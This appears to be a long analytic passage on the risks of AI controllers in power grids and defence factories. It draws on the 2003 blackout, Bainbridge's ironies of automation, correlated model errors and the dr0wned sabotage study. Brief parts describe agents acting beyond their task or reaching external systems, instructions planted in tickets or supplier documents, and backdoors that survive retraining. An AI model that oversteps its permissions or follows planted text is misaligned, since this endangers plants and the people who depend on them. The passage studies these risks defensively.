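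By 15:46, the only step that might still have prevented the blackout was cutting off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron, and even that may have been too late. Another major line disconnected just before 16:06. Within about seven minutes, more than 500 generating units at 265 power plants had gone offline.

The software bug was only part of the cause. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) rejects explanations such as "the alarm processor failed" and traces the blackout to decisions by people and organisations, such as letting trees grow too close to the lines. FirstEnergy's alarms had also failed before, and the company had installed nothing to warn operators of a failure. The same bug would probably have done much less harm in a better-run control room.

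### How engineers found the bug

An internet worm called Blaster had begun spreading three days before the blackout, and many people suspected a connection. A statement in al-Qaeda's name claimed responsibility. The task force's security team found no evidence for either explanation.

The official report's analysis of the alarm failure describes a program that "stalled". The Register reported the specific coding fault after interviewing GE Energy, which made the software. GE's engineers searched about a million lines of alarm code and found a race condition, a fault that appears only when two processes act at almost exactly the same time. Both processes could write to the same data at once, which corrupted it and sent the alarm program into an endless loop. This could happen only within a window of milliseconds, so the engineers had to slow the software down to reproduce the failure. They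 found the fault about eight weeks after the blackout, and GE sent a patch to more than 100 utilities.

The search shows that fixed software can be hard to replay. Unlike a PLC, which runs one program from top to bottom, the Ohio system ran several processes at once, so its behavior also depended on their exact timing. Still, once the engineers had traced the fault to specific code, they could explain why it froze the alarms and correct it without changing the rest of the program.

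A full restart early the next morning restored FirstEnergy's alarms, long before anyone understood why they had failed. Staff had discussed restarting on the afternoon of the blackout but decided against it, because the grid was already in trouble and they would have seen even less of it during the restart.

### Four ways an AI controller can go wrong

AI models can fail through ordinary bugs in the software around them. Four other kinds of failure are more characteristic of the models themselves.

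One failure is the plausible but false answer that CISA warns about. In Ohio, the operators assumed all was well because they saw no alarms. A language model could generate a false report that all is well, including a voltage and a reason.

The regional grid coordinator's state estimator also failed that afternoon, but it showed that something was wrong. Its records listed a disconnected line as in service, so it couldn't fit the readings to them and reported a large mismatch. An engineer corrected the record but forgot to turn the automatic runs back on before he went to lunch, and the tool was out of action for most of four hours. A language model given the same records and readings might point out the conflict, or it might write a smooth summary based on the incorrect record. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on people who supervise automated plants, argued that automatic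 systems should fail obviously, but language models often don't.

Drift is slower. A model becomes less accurate, even though its weights stay the same, when the plant changes and new data no longer resembles its training data. Suppose many households on the solar line start charging their electric cars overnight instead of at midday. Less of the solar power is then used nearby, so a release that was safe last summer may push the voltage over the limit.

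Fixed rules also go out of date, but an engineer who knows about the change can find and correct the outdated number, whereas a learned model has no such number. An agent that relies on a separate voltage calculation should drift less, because the owner can update the records behind that calculation.

Any good controller, learned or fixed, can also hide a fault in the equipment. Bainbridge describes how automatic control compensates for a developing problem, so that nobody sees the trend until it is beyond control. If a heater slowly clogs, for example, the controller opens its steam valve a little further each week and the temperature stays correct. The operators find out when the valve is fully open and the controller can no longer compensate. Monitoring the controller's output, in this case the valve position, gives an earlier warning than monitoring the temperature.

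A third kind of failure occurs when an agent acts beyond its task. A PLC that sets an export cap cannot read a file on another server, but an agent chooses among tools, some of which may do more than the job requires. An agent told to keep the solar line within its limits might operate a switch on a neighbouring line, even with no attacker involved. Several incidents came to light in 2026 in which AI laboratories' agents reached external computer systems during tests or training, though none of those agents controlled a plant. The owner can repair this failure by removing the permission that allowed it, without having to understand the model.

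The last kind depends on context. An agent may handle a request correctly one day and wrongly the next because a different maintenance note was open. Testing the request on its own would not reveal the fault. Ten notes that may each be present or absent give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and all ten can appear in more than 3.6 million different orders, so testers can try only a small sample.

| Failure | Trigger | How visible it is | Can engineers reproduce it? | Usual repair | Where it can spread |
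|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding fault, as in Ohio | Rare input or timing | Varies; the Ohio fault was silent | Yes, sometimes with great effort | Correct the code | Every copy where the trigger occurs |
| Plausible false answer | Often unclear | Low | Sometimes, with the full input | Check the answer outside the model | Sites that ask similar questions |
| Drift | Gradual change in the plant | Low at first | Yes, by comparing old and new data | Update records or retrain | Sites that change in the same way |
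| Acting beyond the task | A goal combined with excess permissions | High in equipment logs, if someone reads them | Sometimes | Remove the permission | Sites with the same permissions |
| Context-dependent error | A combination of text and data | Low | Only with a complete record | Restrict the input, check outside the model | Sites that receive the same text |

CISA also warns of false alarms, which may stop a plant unnecessarily or distract its operators. False alarms are at least easy to notice, but operators who have had too many may ignore a real alarm.

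### Attack, accident or model error?

Suppose the voltage on the solar line reaches 1.054 after the agent approves a release. Someone may have planted an instruction in a ticket or falsified the solar plants' reports, a clerk may have recorded a plant on the wrong phase, or the agent may have misjudged the request. The command log looks the same in each case, with one approval followed by one overvoltage.

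An investigator can rule out some of these causes fairly quickly. Comparing the reported voltages with smart-meter readings exposes false reports, and a visit to the site shows whether the wiring matches the records. A checksum shows whether anyone has changed the weights since delivery. The investigator can then rerun the agent on the same input, removing one document at a time, to see whether the decision changes.

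If the model's output is partly random, one replay proves little. Suppose the agent wrongly approves this request in 2 percent of runs. The chance that 100 replays would all come out correctly is

(1 − 0.02)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

so about one investigator in eight would see nothing wrong. Showing that a particular ticket raises the error rate might take thousands of runs with and without it. On a simulated line this is affordable, but only if the owner kept the complete input and can still run the same version of the model. If the supplier has retired that version, the investigator can't repeat the decision.

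Even a clear result may not show whether the error was an attack or an accident. If the error disappears when the investigator removes a contractor's ticket, the ticket probably triggered it. But a tired contractor who writes "already approved, please go ahead" after a phone call could cause the same error as an attacker. The difference is the writer's intent, so the investigator will have to ask the contractor about it.

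Operators had trouble telling attacks from faults before AI. Staff at the smaller Polish heat plant mistook an attack for a contractor's error, and many people mistook the 2003 blackout for an attack. The task force that investigated the blackout found that technical staff at some utilities lacked the tools, documents and skills to investigate faults in their own control-room software. An AI model's opacity makes the cause of a failure harder to find and, as CISA notes, can slow recovery.

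If the owner mistakes an attack for a bug and restarts everything, the restart may erase the evidence and leave the attacker in the network. The opposite mistake may keep the plant idle while investigators search for an intruder who doesn't exist. Whether the cause is an attack or a bug, a sensible response is to withdraw the agent's permission to act, save its records, and only then start repairs.

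### Why retraining doesn't prove a fault is gone

Once the GE engineers found the race condition, they knew what the patch had to prevent. A developer who retrains a model on examples of its mistakes knows less about what to fix. Retraining adjusts many weights at once, and the model may learn to handle those examples but still fail on slightly different ones. It may also get worse at something it used to do well. The backdoors that survived safety training in *Sleeper Agents* show that corrective training can leave a serious fault in place.

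Passing a test afterwards provides only limited reassurance. GE's alarm software had run for more than three million hours without triggering the bug. By the rule of thumb that n trouble-free cases support an error rate below about 3/n, that record suggested less than one such failure per million hours. But 100 utilities running the software continuously would accumulate 876,000 hours a year, so they could still have nearly one failure a year between them.

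A GE manager told The Register he wasn't sure that more testing would have found the fault. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at SRI International, thought this excused the industry too easily, because makers of critical systems were ignoring a large body of research on how to build robust software. Both may be right, since careful design can prevent a race condition that testing would almost never reveal.

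Butler and Finelli of NASA conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical methods can't establish the very high reliability that life-critical software needs. Their argument applies to all software, not just AI. But engineers can also examine the code of fixed software, whereas most of their evidence about a large AI model comes from tests.

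Retraining can still be the right repair, particularly for drift, where the owner knows what has changed and can compare the model's outputs with recent measurements. For other faults, a fixed check outside the model is often better, such as a rule that no export cap may rise while an independent meter reads above 1.05. This check would leave the fault in the model but prevent one of its harmful results.

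### Bainbridge's argument about lost skill

Somebody has to run the plant while engineers look for the cause. Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation makes people worse at this, because it leaves them to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, but deprives them of the practice that both jobs require.

Experiments have shown that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Plants therefore use automatic alarms, but Bainbridge asked who would notice when the alarms stopped working. She suggested "alarms on alarms" for such cases. She also doubted the old remedy of making operators keep a log, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Twenty years later, operators in an Ohio control room took nearly an hour and a half to notice that their alarms had failed.

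Taking over manual control also requires practice. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, but a beginner overshoots and has to correct. These skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may have lost them. Operators who controlled plants by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn what the process was doing. Someone who takes over suddenly has no time for that. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so the job also requires more skill than normal operation.

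The paper draws on earlier studies and reports no new experiment. It also covers conventional automation, so AI does not cause the whole problem. With a general-purpose model, however, staff also lose practice in judgement. Fixed software already adjusts the equipment on the solar line, but dispatchers still get practice in weighing requests from solar plants. They lose that practice if the agent decides those requests.

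An AI adviser may have a similar effect. Bainbridge expected people who follow a computer's advice to react more slowly than people who work out the actions themselves, and to get no practice in thinking. So an owner who leaves the final decision to a person can't assume that the person will stay able to make it without the AI.

Some loss of operator skill may be worth accepting if the controller fails less often. Suppose an old controller fails ten times a year and practised operators mishandle one failure in 20, which gives one accident every two years. If a better controller fails once a year and rusty operators mishandle one failure in four, accidents fall to one every four years. But this calculation treats all accidents as equally bad. The remaining failures may also be the strangest, which operators are least prepared to handle. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated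 systems may need the greatest investment in training.

### What manual fallback requires

Operators can't take over from an AI controller until they know it has failed. A signal that the model is running is not enough, as the restart in Ohio showed. The owner of the solar line could regularly give the agent test requests with known answers and block any resulting commands. This would catch an agent that had stopped working properly, though probably not one that fails only in unusual circumstances.

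The operators then need a fallback. CISA accepts two, conventional automation and manual control, which are very different in practice. On the solar line, the owner can freeze the export caps, leave the short fixed rule running, and let dispatchers handle requests by phone. This wastes some solar power. At Yokkaichi, people would have to go back to adjusting the two valves themselves, about 96 times a day. If the owner had removed the means of setting the valves by hand, the plant would have no fallback.

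Operators need information that doesn't depend on the AI. CISA recommends training staff to check an AI model's output against other evidence, such as vibration sensors, voltage readings or their own senses. Bainbridge thought the most important displays should be wired directly to the process, with computer screens for the details. That still seems sensible for a few critical measurements, but wiring every smart meter on a power line to a dial would be impractical.

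People must also have enough time to respond. If they have several minutes to work out what is happening, they may be able to stabilise the process by hand. If a dangerous failure develops within seconds, the plant needs an automatic response. Bainbridge thought that if engineers can't provide one and the possible harm is unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. If a process is simple and cheap to stop, automatic shutdown avoids the problem.

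Finally, enough people must have practised recently. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or use a simulator if that is impractical. A very basic simulator can teach operators how a process generally behaves, but they need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. The solar line's owner could have dispatchers decide all requests without the agent one day a month and compare their decisions with what the agent would have done. The comparison would also provide some of the missing evidence on how well people do the job.

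Ukrainian crews restored power by hand within hours in 2015 because they had manual controls, the skill to use them, and a limited number of substations to visit. A company that runs many sites with the same AI model has to consider how many of them could fail on the same day.

### One model at ten sites

Suppose a company runs ten sites, and each has a 10 percent chance of a serious AI failure in a given year. The company can expect an average of 10 × 0.1 = 1 failure a year, whether or not the sites tend to fail together. But the chance of a company-wide disaster depends almost entirely on how closely the failures are linked.

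| | Sites fail independently | Sites always fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures in a year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that no site fails | 35% | 90% |
| Chance that all ten fail | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 |

If the sites fail independently, the company has a failed site in most years and can send crews there from the other nine. If all ten always fail together, nine years out of ten are quiet on average, and in the other year every site needs help at once. During the quiet years, managers could easily decide that they no longer need the crews.

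Real sites would fall somewhere between these extremes, and even a small shared risk matters a great deal. Let s be the chance of a fault that stops all ten sites, and q the chance that any one site fails for reasons of its own. The chance that all ten fail is then

s + (1 − s)·q¹⁰

If each site's total risk stays at 10 percent and s is only 1 percent, the result is about 1 in 100, which is a hundred million times the figure for independent failures.

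Common-cause failure also occurs in fixed software. On 19 July 2024, an update to CrowdStrike's security software sent more than 8 million Windows computers into a loop of restarts, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. The fault was simple. Vumetric's *CrowdStrike Reveals Root Cause of Global System Outages* (2024) explains that one component allowed for 21 input values but another received only 20, and the update required a comparison with the 21st.

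Recovery was quick for a failure of that size. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99 percent of the affected type of software was online again by 29 July. Engineers had added a check for this kind of error on 25 July, according to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024). The crashes were obvious, and engineers could correct the specific mismatch that caused them. If an AI model at ten sites began to approve slightly unsafe requests, the failure might not be obvious, and there might be no specific error for engineers to correct.

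Systems that share a software fault fail together only if something triggers it in all of them at once. More than 100 utilities used the GE product that had the alarm bug, but The Register reports that the bug had not appeared anywhere else. It needed a rare coincidence of timing, which occurred in only one control room. CrowdStrike's update, by contrast, carried the trigger to millions of computers at once. For an AI model, the trigger could be an update, a date, a notice that a supplier sends to every customer, or a region-wide heatwave.

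The ten sites may still have different pumps and wiring, but if one general-purpose model controls them all, they no longer differ in how decisions are made.

### Would different models fail together?

Operators could use different models at different sites, or have several models vote on each decision. Software engineers tried the same idea decades ago and called it N-version programming. Separate teams write their own versions of a program, the versions run side by side, and the majority decides. The method achieves its full benefit only if the versions fail independently.

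Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Programmers working separately wrote 27 versions from the same specification, and each version went through a million tests. Ganssle, editor of the engineering publication *The Embedded Muse*, quotes their conclusion that the results ruled out independence at the 99 percent confidence level. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, add that the individual versions were extremely reliable, but that several failed on the same input substantially more often than expected by chance. Apparently, people who work separately can still make mistakes on the same difficult part of a problem.

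Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of misrepresenting it. The original conclusion was limited to one programming problem, and extra versions can still be useful when their failures aren't independent. But without independence, an engineer can't simply multiply the failure rates together, as was done to get the one-in-ten-billion figure for the ten sites.

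Language models seem to share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on several collections of tasks, the largest covering 349 models, and found that when two models were both wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. Agreement was higher between models with shared characteristics and between more accurate models. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on more than 99.8 percent of the questions that both got wrong. An owner who buys the two best models on the market may therefore get less variety than expected, even if the models come from different companies.

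*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured the errors of three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. If n forecasters have errors of equal size, with correlation ρ between each pair, then averaging their forecasts multiplies the typical error by

√((1 + (n − 1)·ρ) / n)

Averaging three models with independent errors reduces the typical error by 42 percent compared with a single model. If their errors have a correlation of 0.77, the reduction is only 8 percent. The paper gives a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but takes that range from earlier research, so the comparison with people is rough. Measuring the correlation on forecasts also overstates the problem somewhat, because a surprising event makes every reasonable forecaster wrong in the same direction.

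Voting among models can be less accurate than using one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 percent correctly. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. All 15 were wrong on 1.6 percent of the questions. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on only about 0.003 percent, even if each model had been right just half the time.

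None of these tests involved a plant. Legal questions and forecasts draw on knowledge that many models learned from similar text, whereas an agent on a power line can run a calculation and read meters. In the simulated nuclear control room, the four models' failures did not overlap, which suggests that different models may not tend to fail together, though this result may have been mostly chance. Using different models probably reduces the risk that all ten sites fail together, but nobody has good figures for how much.

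A different kind of check, such as a relay that measures voltage, is more independent than a second language model. The relay doesn't learn from text, so a misleading notice sent to every site can't affect it, although ten relays of the same make could still share a fault. The company can also install each update at one site first and wait before installing it at the others. If a bad update causes a failure during that period, one site fails instead of ten. Waiting doesn't help against a backdoor set to activate on a fixed date or a heatwave that reaches every site on the same afternoon, so the company still needs enough trained people to run more than one site by hand.

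## Factories and defence production

A factory can run at full speed for months while shipping faulty parts, and nobody learns of the fault until a part breaks in use. By contrast, when the voltage on a power line leaves its normal range, meters show it within seconds.

Someone who attacks a factory may want to stop production, spoil the product without anyone noticing, or steal the designs. *A Survey of Cybersecurity of Digital Manufacturing* (2020) sorts attacks by similar aims, with finer divisions such as counterfeiting. A stopped production line is obvious, so the owner can start repairs at once. Stealing designs doesn't harm the factory itself, but it lets a competitor copy the product and an enemy study it for weak points. Collecting the drawings for an AI model makes theft more rewarding, as it does with a power line's operating data.

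AI probably matters most in attacks meant to spoil the product. Factory owners rely on inspection to find faulty parts, and AI software has begun to do some of this inspection.

### A sabotaged propeller

Hidden sabotage of a product doesn't require AI. Belikovetsky, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2016), in *dr0wned*, demonstrated it with a desktop 3D printer and a drone that cost about $500. Their imagined victim was a hobbyist who prints his own replacement propellers. The researchers used the internet to replace the design file on his computer with one for a propeller with an internal weakness. The printer followed the altered file just as it would have followed the original, and the finished propeller looked normal.

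The drone flew for more than five minutes without trouble on four propellers made from the original file. The researchers then replaced one of them with a sabotaged propeller. The drone made three fast climbs normally, but the sabotaged propeller broke during the fourth, 1 minute and 43 seconds into the flight, and the fall wrecked the drone.

The researchers had to print trial propellers on the same model of printer and test them on the same model of drone to find a change that delayed the failure. Some altered propellers broke within seconds, and one kind of damage that the researchers expected to matter had almost no effect. Stuxnet's slow damage to centrifuges also required testing on a replica.

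The experiment involved a plastic part, a single sabotaged flight and a victim who checked the printed part only by eye. Belikovetsky and colleagues argue that similar attacks could work on industrial printers that make metal parts, but they did not test this. They also note that industrial manufacturers usually test functional parts after production, for example with an ultrasound scan, which can show internal flaws. A hidden defect may also change the part's weight, which can be checked with an inexpensive scale. Someone attacking a well-run factory therefore has to get past the inspection as well as compromise the printer.

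### One model that makes the part and inspects it

In a conventional machine shop, a planner schedules the work, a programmer turns the drawing into commands for a computer-controlled (CNC) cutting machine, and an inspector measures the result. A quality manager is responsible for the finished batch. An attacker who alters the machine's commands relies on the inspector not noticing.

AI already does part of the programmer's job. Fortune (2025) describes a manufacturer that used software from the London company CloudNC to write a machine program in 7 minutes, which a person then refined for 15 minutes. The whole job previously took 90 minutes. The person's refinement also serves as a check on the AI, but it now takes up about two-thirds of the programming time, so a manager who wants to go faster will probably try to shorten it first.

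If one model did all these jobs, one piece of false information could affect them all. For example, a metal bracket's wall should be 4.0 millimetres thick, give or take 0.1, but someone changes the figure to 3.6 in the file that the model reads. The model writes a program for that thickness and the machine cuts it accurately. The model then draws up the inspection from the same file, so the inspection also checks for 3.6 millimetres.

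| Drawing used for the inspection | Required thickness | Measured thickness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The altered file | 3.6 mm | 3.6 mm | Pass |
| The customer's own copy | 4.0 mm | 3.6 mm | Reject |

The measurement is correct in both rows. The first inspection fails to catch the error because it relies on the same altered file as the machining. False data got past the gate on the solar line in the same way. This weakness predates AI, since a human programmer and a human inspector who both worked from the altered file would make the same mistake.

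If the same model writes the program for making a bracket and inspects the finished part, one error can affect both steps, even when the drawing is correct. A sentence planted in a supplier's document might lead the model to treat a thinner wall as acceptable. The model could then write a program for the thinner wall and approve the finished bracket. A backdoor could have the same effect, as could an accidental misreading of an old drawing if the model repeats it at inspection.

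AI can also catch faults that people miss, because it can inspect every part, while people often have time only for a sample. If a batch of 1,000 brackets contains 20 faulty ones and an AI inspector recognises a faulty bracket only half the time, the chance that it misses all 20 is about one in a million, provided its misses are independent. For everyday faults, such as those from a worn cutting tool, a mediocre inspection of every part may therefore be much better than a careful inspection of a few. But if the model has come to accept a thinner wall, its misses are not independent, and it will pass all 20 brackets with that fault.

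### Sampling, and what it depends on

Factories have long had ways to catch faults that the people on the line have missed. One is to take a random sample from each batch and test it, sometimes until the parts break. If a share p of the parts is faulty, the sample contains n parts, and the test recognises a faulty part with probability d, then the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − p·d)ⁿ

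This formula assumes the batch is much larger than the sample. If 2 percent of parts are faulty and the sample is 50 parts, the result depends heavily on the quality of the test.

| Chance that the test recognises a faulty part | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 100% | 64% |
| 50% | 39% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 0% | 0% |

Even a perfect test misses the problem in more than a third of batches. A 95 percent chance of catching it would require a sample of 149 parts. That may be practical if the test only measures each part, but destructive testing of 149 parts out of every 1,000 would cut a factory's output by 15 percent.

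The bottom row applies when the compromised model does the testing. A bigger sample doesn't help in that case, because the model would pass every faulty part in it. A good test doesn't help either if the model chooses the sample and picks only sound parts. A person, or a simple random-number program outside the model's control, should choose which parts to test.

Unlike measuring, testing to destruction can expose a fault that nobody thought to look for. A bracket with a thin wall may break below its required load whatever the drawing shows, but the test reveals this only if the load figure comes from a source other than the drawing. The test also has to resemble real use, since the sabotaged propeller in *dr0wned* would have passed a one-minute test flight.

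Even a sound test may well miss a single spoiled batch, but it will probably catch an attacker who spoils every batch. If the test has a 64 percent chance of catching each bad batch, the chance that five in a row all pass is less than 1 percent. By the time one fails, though, the factory may have shipped the earlier ones. Batch records then show which customers have parts from the same material, machine and program. For a part that an AI model programmed, the records should also include the model's version and the documents it read. Otherwise the owner may have to recall everything the model has worked on since its last update, which could include several products at several sites.

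Factories also separate duties, so that nobody approves their own work. Two copies of one model with different job titles don't provide the same protection. In the simulated nuclear control room, an AI safety adviser running on the same model as the operators helped one crew but apparently not the other. A conventional measuring machine that compares each part with the customer's drawing is a more independent check, like the voltage relay on the solar line.

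### AI in American defence plants

Plants differ in how far they already combine making and checking in one system. The closest match to the combination described above appears in *The Future of American Production*, a page by Hadrian, a US company that makes precision parts for defence customers. It describes Opus, an "AI-powered" platform that interprets older designs and automates both manufacturing and inspection. The newsletter Defense Tech Signals reports that Opus also automates programming and scheduling, and that in March 2026 Hadrian opened a factory in Alabama, in partnership with the US Navy, to make submarine components.

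Lockheed Martin (2025) announced an agreement for Hadrian to install a production cell at one of its missile sites, with CNC machines, robots, inspection equipment and Hadrian's software. The parts would go into products including Patriot and THAAD interceptors, according to a Lockheed list quoted by the defence publisher Janes. Hadrian has since started a 3D-printing division for defence parts, according to Digital Engineering 24/7's *Hadrian Starts Up Additive Manufacturing Division* (2026), so its defence work now includes the kind of process attacked in *dr0wned*.

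Hadrian's description leaves open whether a single model does everything. A platform can consist of many programs, and inspection may use fixed tolerances and ordinary measuring machines, in which case a mistake in the AI's machine program would show up at inspection. Hadrian does not explain on its page which arrangement it uses, and a customer would need to know.

Anduril, which makes drones and other weapons, began producing its Fury combat drone at the Arsenal-1 plant in Ohio in March 2026, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Look Inside Anduril’s New Factory as Collaborative Combat Aircraft Production Begins*. WYSU's *Anduril Industries shows off first Ohio-built autonomous drone* (2026) reports that the company presented the first finished drone in July. The drone flies itself, but that is not evidence of how much AI is used to build it. Janes describes the company's factory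 software, ArsenalOS, as an interface that links different programs to improve coordination.

Anduril also plans to use ArsenalOS at Arsenal-2, a shipyard in Maryland that should begin making submarine parts in 2030. The software will connect workflows, the movement of materials, inspection procedures and records, and show workers and managers the state of production, according to El Español's *Anduril invierte 3.700 millones de dólares en un nuevo astillero* (2026). Software that only displays and coordinates has limited authority, but an intruder who could change the inspection procedures in it might not need any other access to do harm.

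Gecko Robotics will supply Anduril with robots and AI software that inspect submarine components for flaws. MarineLink's *Gecko Robotics, Anduril to Accelerate American Shipbuilding with Robotics, AI* repeats the company's claims that its technology has cut inspection times for forged parts by up to 90 percent and that people with no experience can become productive after as little as an hour's training.

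The U.S. Navy is paying the software company Palantir and others $448 million for its Ship OS programme. OODA Loop's *Navy, Palantir Announce $448M 'Ship OS' AI Tool for Shipbuilding and Repair* reports that Ship OS will collect construction and maintenance data from four public and two private shipyards. The Navy reports that in trials, submarine schedule planning at one yard fell from 160 hours of work to under 10 minutes, and material review at another fell from weeks to under an hour. These self-reported figures measure speed rather than the quality of the decisions.

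Scheduling mistakes cause delays and raise costs, but they don't usually weaken a hull. Mistakes in material review could be more serious, because in manufacturing the term often means deciding whether to use, repair or scrap a part that has failed inspection. If the Navy uses it that way, the software is already helping with quality decisions. One speaker at a briefing reported by DefenseScoop compared Ship OS to an "Iron Man" suit for shipyard workers, which suggests that people still make the decisions.

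| Software | Work described in public | Apparent authority |
|---|---|---|
| Opus | Interprets designs, programs machines, inspects, schedules | Automates production and inspection; final approval unclear |
| ArsenalOS | Connects workflows, materials, inspection steps and records | Coordinates; people see the results |
| Gecko's inspection software | Helps find flaws in components | Guides inspectors; final approval unclear |
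| Ship OS | Gathers shipyard data, helps plan work and review materials | Seems to be an adviser |

The announcements about these systems don't describe any attacks on them. The danger that a model introduces a fault and then approves the faulty work is therefore an inference from how such systems could work, and the evidence for it is weaker than for the attacks on power and water. The lack of public reports isn't very reassuring, because defence contractors report cyber incidents to the government and have reasons not to publicise them.

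### Why faults in weapons are hard to find

Car manufacturers usually learn of a weak part within a few years, when the cars come in for repair. A missile may lie unused in a depot for a decade, so a hidden fault may not show until someone fires the missile and it fails.

Armed forces can test stored missiles by firing them, but each firing uses one up. If 2 percent of a stock is faulty and the army fires five, the chance of seeing even one failure is about 10 percent. A fault that affects every missile from a certain month is easier to detect, provided batch records show which missiles those are. Inspectors can check many more missiles with X-rays and electrical tests, but only for faults that somebody has thought of.

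The small number of suppliers makes it harder to stop using suspect components. Two shipyards build the Navy's Virginia-class submarines, and both are short of capacity, according to American Machinist's *Anduril’s Multi-Billion-Dollar Brownfield Plan to Boost Sub Program*. If one of them had to set aside a year's worth of components, the Navy would have few other companies to order replacements from. Suppliers may also come to share software. *Navy Partners With Palantir for $448 Million AI Submarine Shipbuilding Deal* (2025) reports that the Navy is choosing up to 100 critical suppliers for the early phases of Ship OS. A fault in the shared system could then affect several companies at once.

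Secrecy limits who can look for faults in a defence product. Arsenal-1's planned products include a classified one, according to Breaking Defense's *As Fury production starts, Anduril pledging a different production approach at Arsenal-1* (2026), and an outside laboratory can't simply buy one and take it apart. Secrecy also makes sabotage harder, because an attacker who has never seen the drawings will struggle to design a fault that appears only in use. It may protect less well against an attacker who can mislead the plant's own AI model, which already has the drawings.

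The US government wants defence output to rise quickly. The Navy has 291 ships but is legally required to have 355, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Navy Shipbuilding Plan Signals Industrial Shift*. It orders two Virginia-class submarines a year, but Portal Obronny's *Anduril wchodzi do programu Virginia* reports that the yards have built only about 1.1 to 1.2 a year since 2022. In March 2026, Axios' *Massive Anduril weapons plant preps for production* reported that the war in Iran was using up American munitions.

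The Navy's contract for Arsenal-2 also creates a financial incentive to keep production going. It is worth up to $2.9 billion and ties payments to production results, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anduril’s $3.7B Arsenal-2 yard to make Virginia-class parts*. These terms protect taxpayers from paying for an idle shipyard, but protect them from only those hidden faults that the Navy's acceptance tests can find.

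Factories that expand quickly also rely on inexperienced staff. Hadrian advertises that Opus can train technicians in 30 days or less. A technician with a month's experience may run a machine well with the software's help but is less likely than a veteran to question a part the software has approved. The companies can fairly reply that experienced machinists and inspectors are scarce, so the alternative may be fewer parts and longer waits for inspection.

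### US rules for defence suppliers

The Pentagon's main cybersecurity programme for its suppliers, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), is mostly about keeping information secret. A company that handles sensitive but unclassified material, such as technical drawings, has to meet 110 security requirements. From November 2026, many of these companies would also have needed an outside assessor to confirm that they did.

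On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended that step. For now, its new contracts can require no more than self-assessments under CMMC, according to National Law Review's *CMMC Phase 2*. Holland & Knight's *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* explains that contractors must still meet the 110 requirements and report cyber incidents within 72 hours, and that the government can still make some checks itself. The Pentagon said it needed to bring in more suppliers and deliver equipment faster.

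Small companies had good reason to complain about outside security assessments. At a congressional hearing on 18 November, the head of a five-person company testified that he had been quoted almost $200,000 to prepare for and pass one. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* also reports testimony from a manufacturer who sends parts out for specialised work such as heat treatment. She can't remove the secret details from a drawing without removing what the subcontractor needs, and she fears losing subcontractors that can't meet the security rules. Expensive assessments could leave the military with even fewer suppliers. Still, a company that assesses its own security can overlook its own mistakes, as can an AI model that inspects the parts it makes.

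The Pentagon has not settled what will replace the suspended assessments. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the department received more than 1,100 responses, over half of them supporting the pause, and is considering the resilience of operational technology. In October the Pentagon's task force outlined short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). Addressing factory equipment would fill a gap, because the present rules mainly address theft. They make it harder for an intruder to alter a drawing, but complying with them doesn't show whether a finished part matches the drawing.

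The annual defence law that Congress passed in December 2025 requires a team to set standards for testing AI models and a security policy for AI used within the Pentagon, covering risks such as poisoned training data. Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) also describes a ban, with exceptions, on AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek and from several countries. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gives the deadline for the security policy as June 2026, 180 days after the law passed.

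Section 1513 of the same law, which matters more to suppliers, orders the Pentagon to write security requirements for the AI it acquires. The law firm Freshfields quotes a list of risks that includes tampering, poisoned data and theft. The Pentagon must then add the requirements to its contract rules and to CMMC, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026). Congress therefore chose to build AI security on CMMC about seven months before the Pentagon suspended the programme's outside assessments.

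Crowell & Moring say the requirements apply to contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the Pentagon. A machine shop that uses an AI model to make missile brackets is arguably using it for its own purposes, so it is unclear whether the final rules will cover it. In the meantime, the shop's customer can require in the purchase contract that someone inspect the brackets against the customer's own drawing, using equipment that the shop's AI model can't control.
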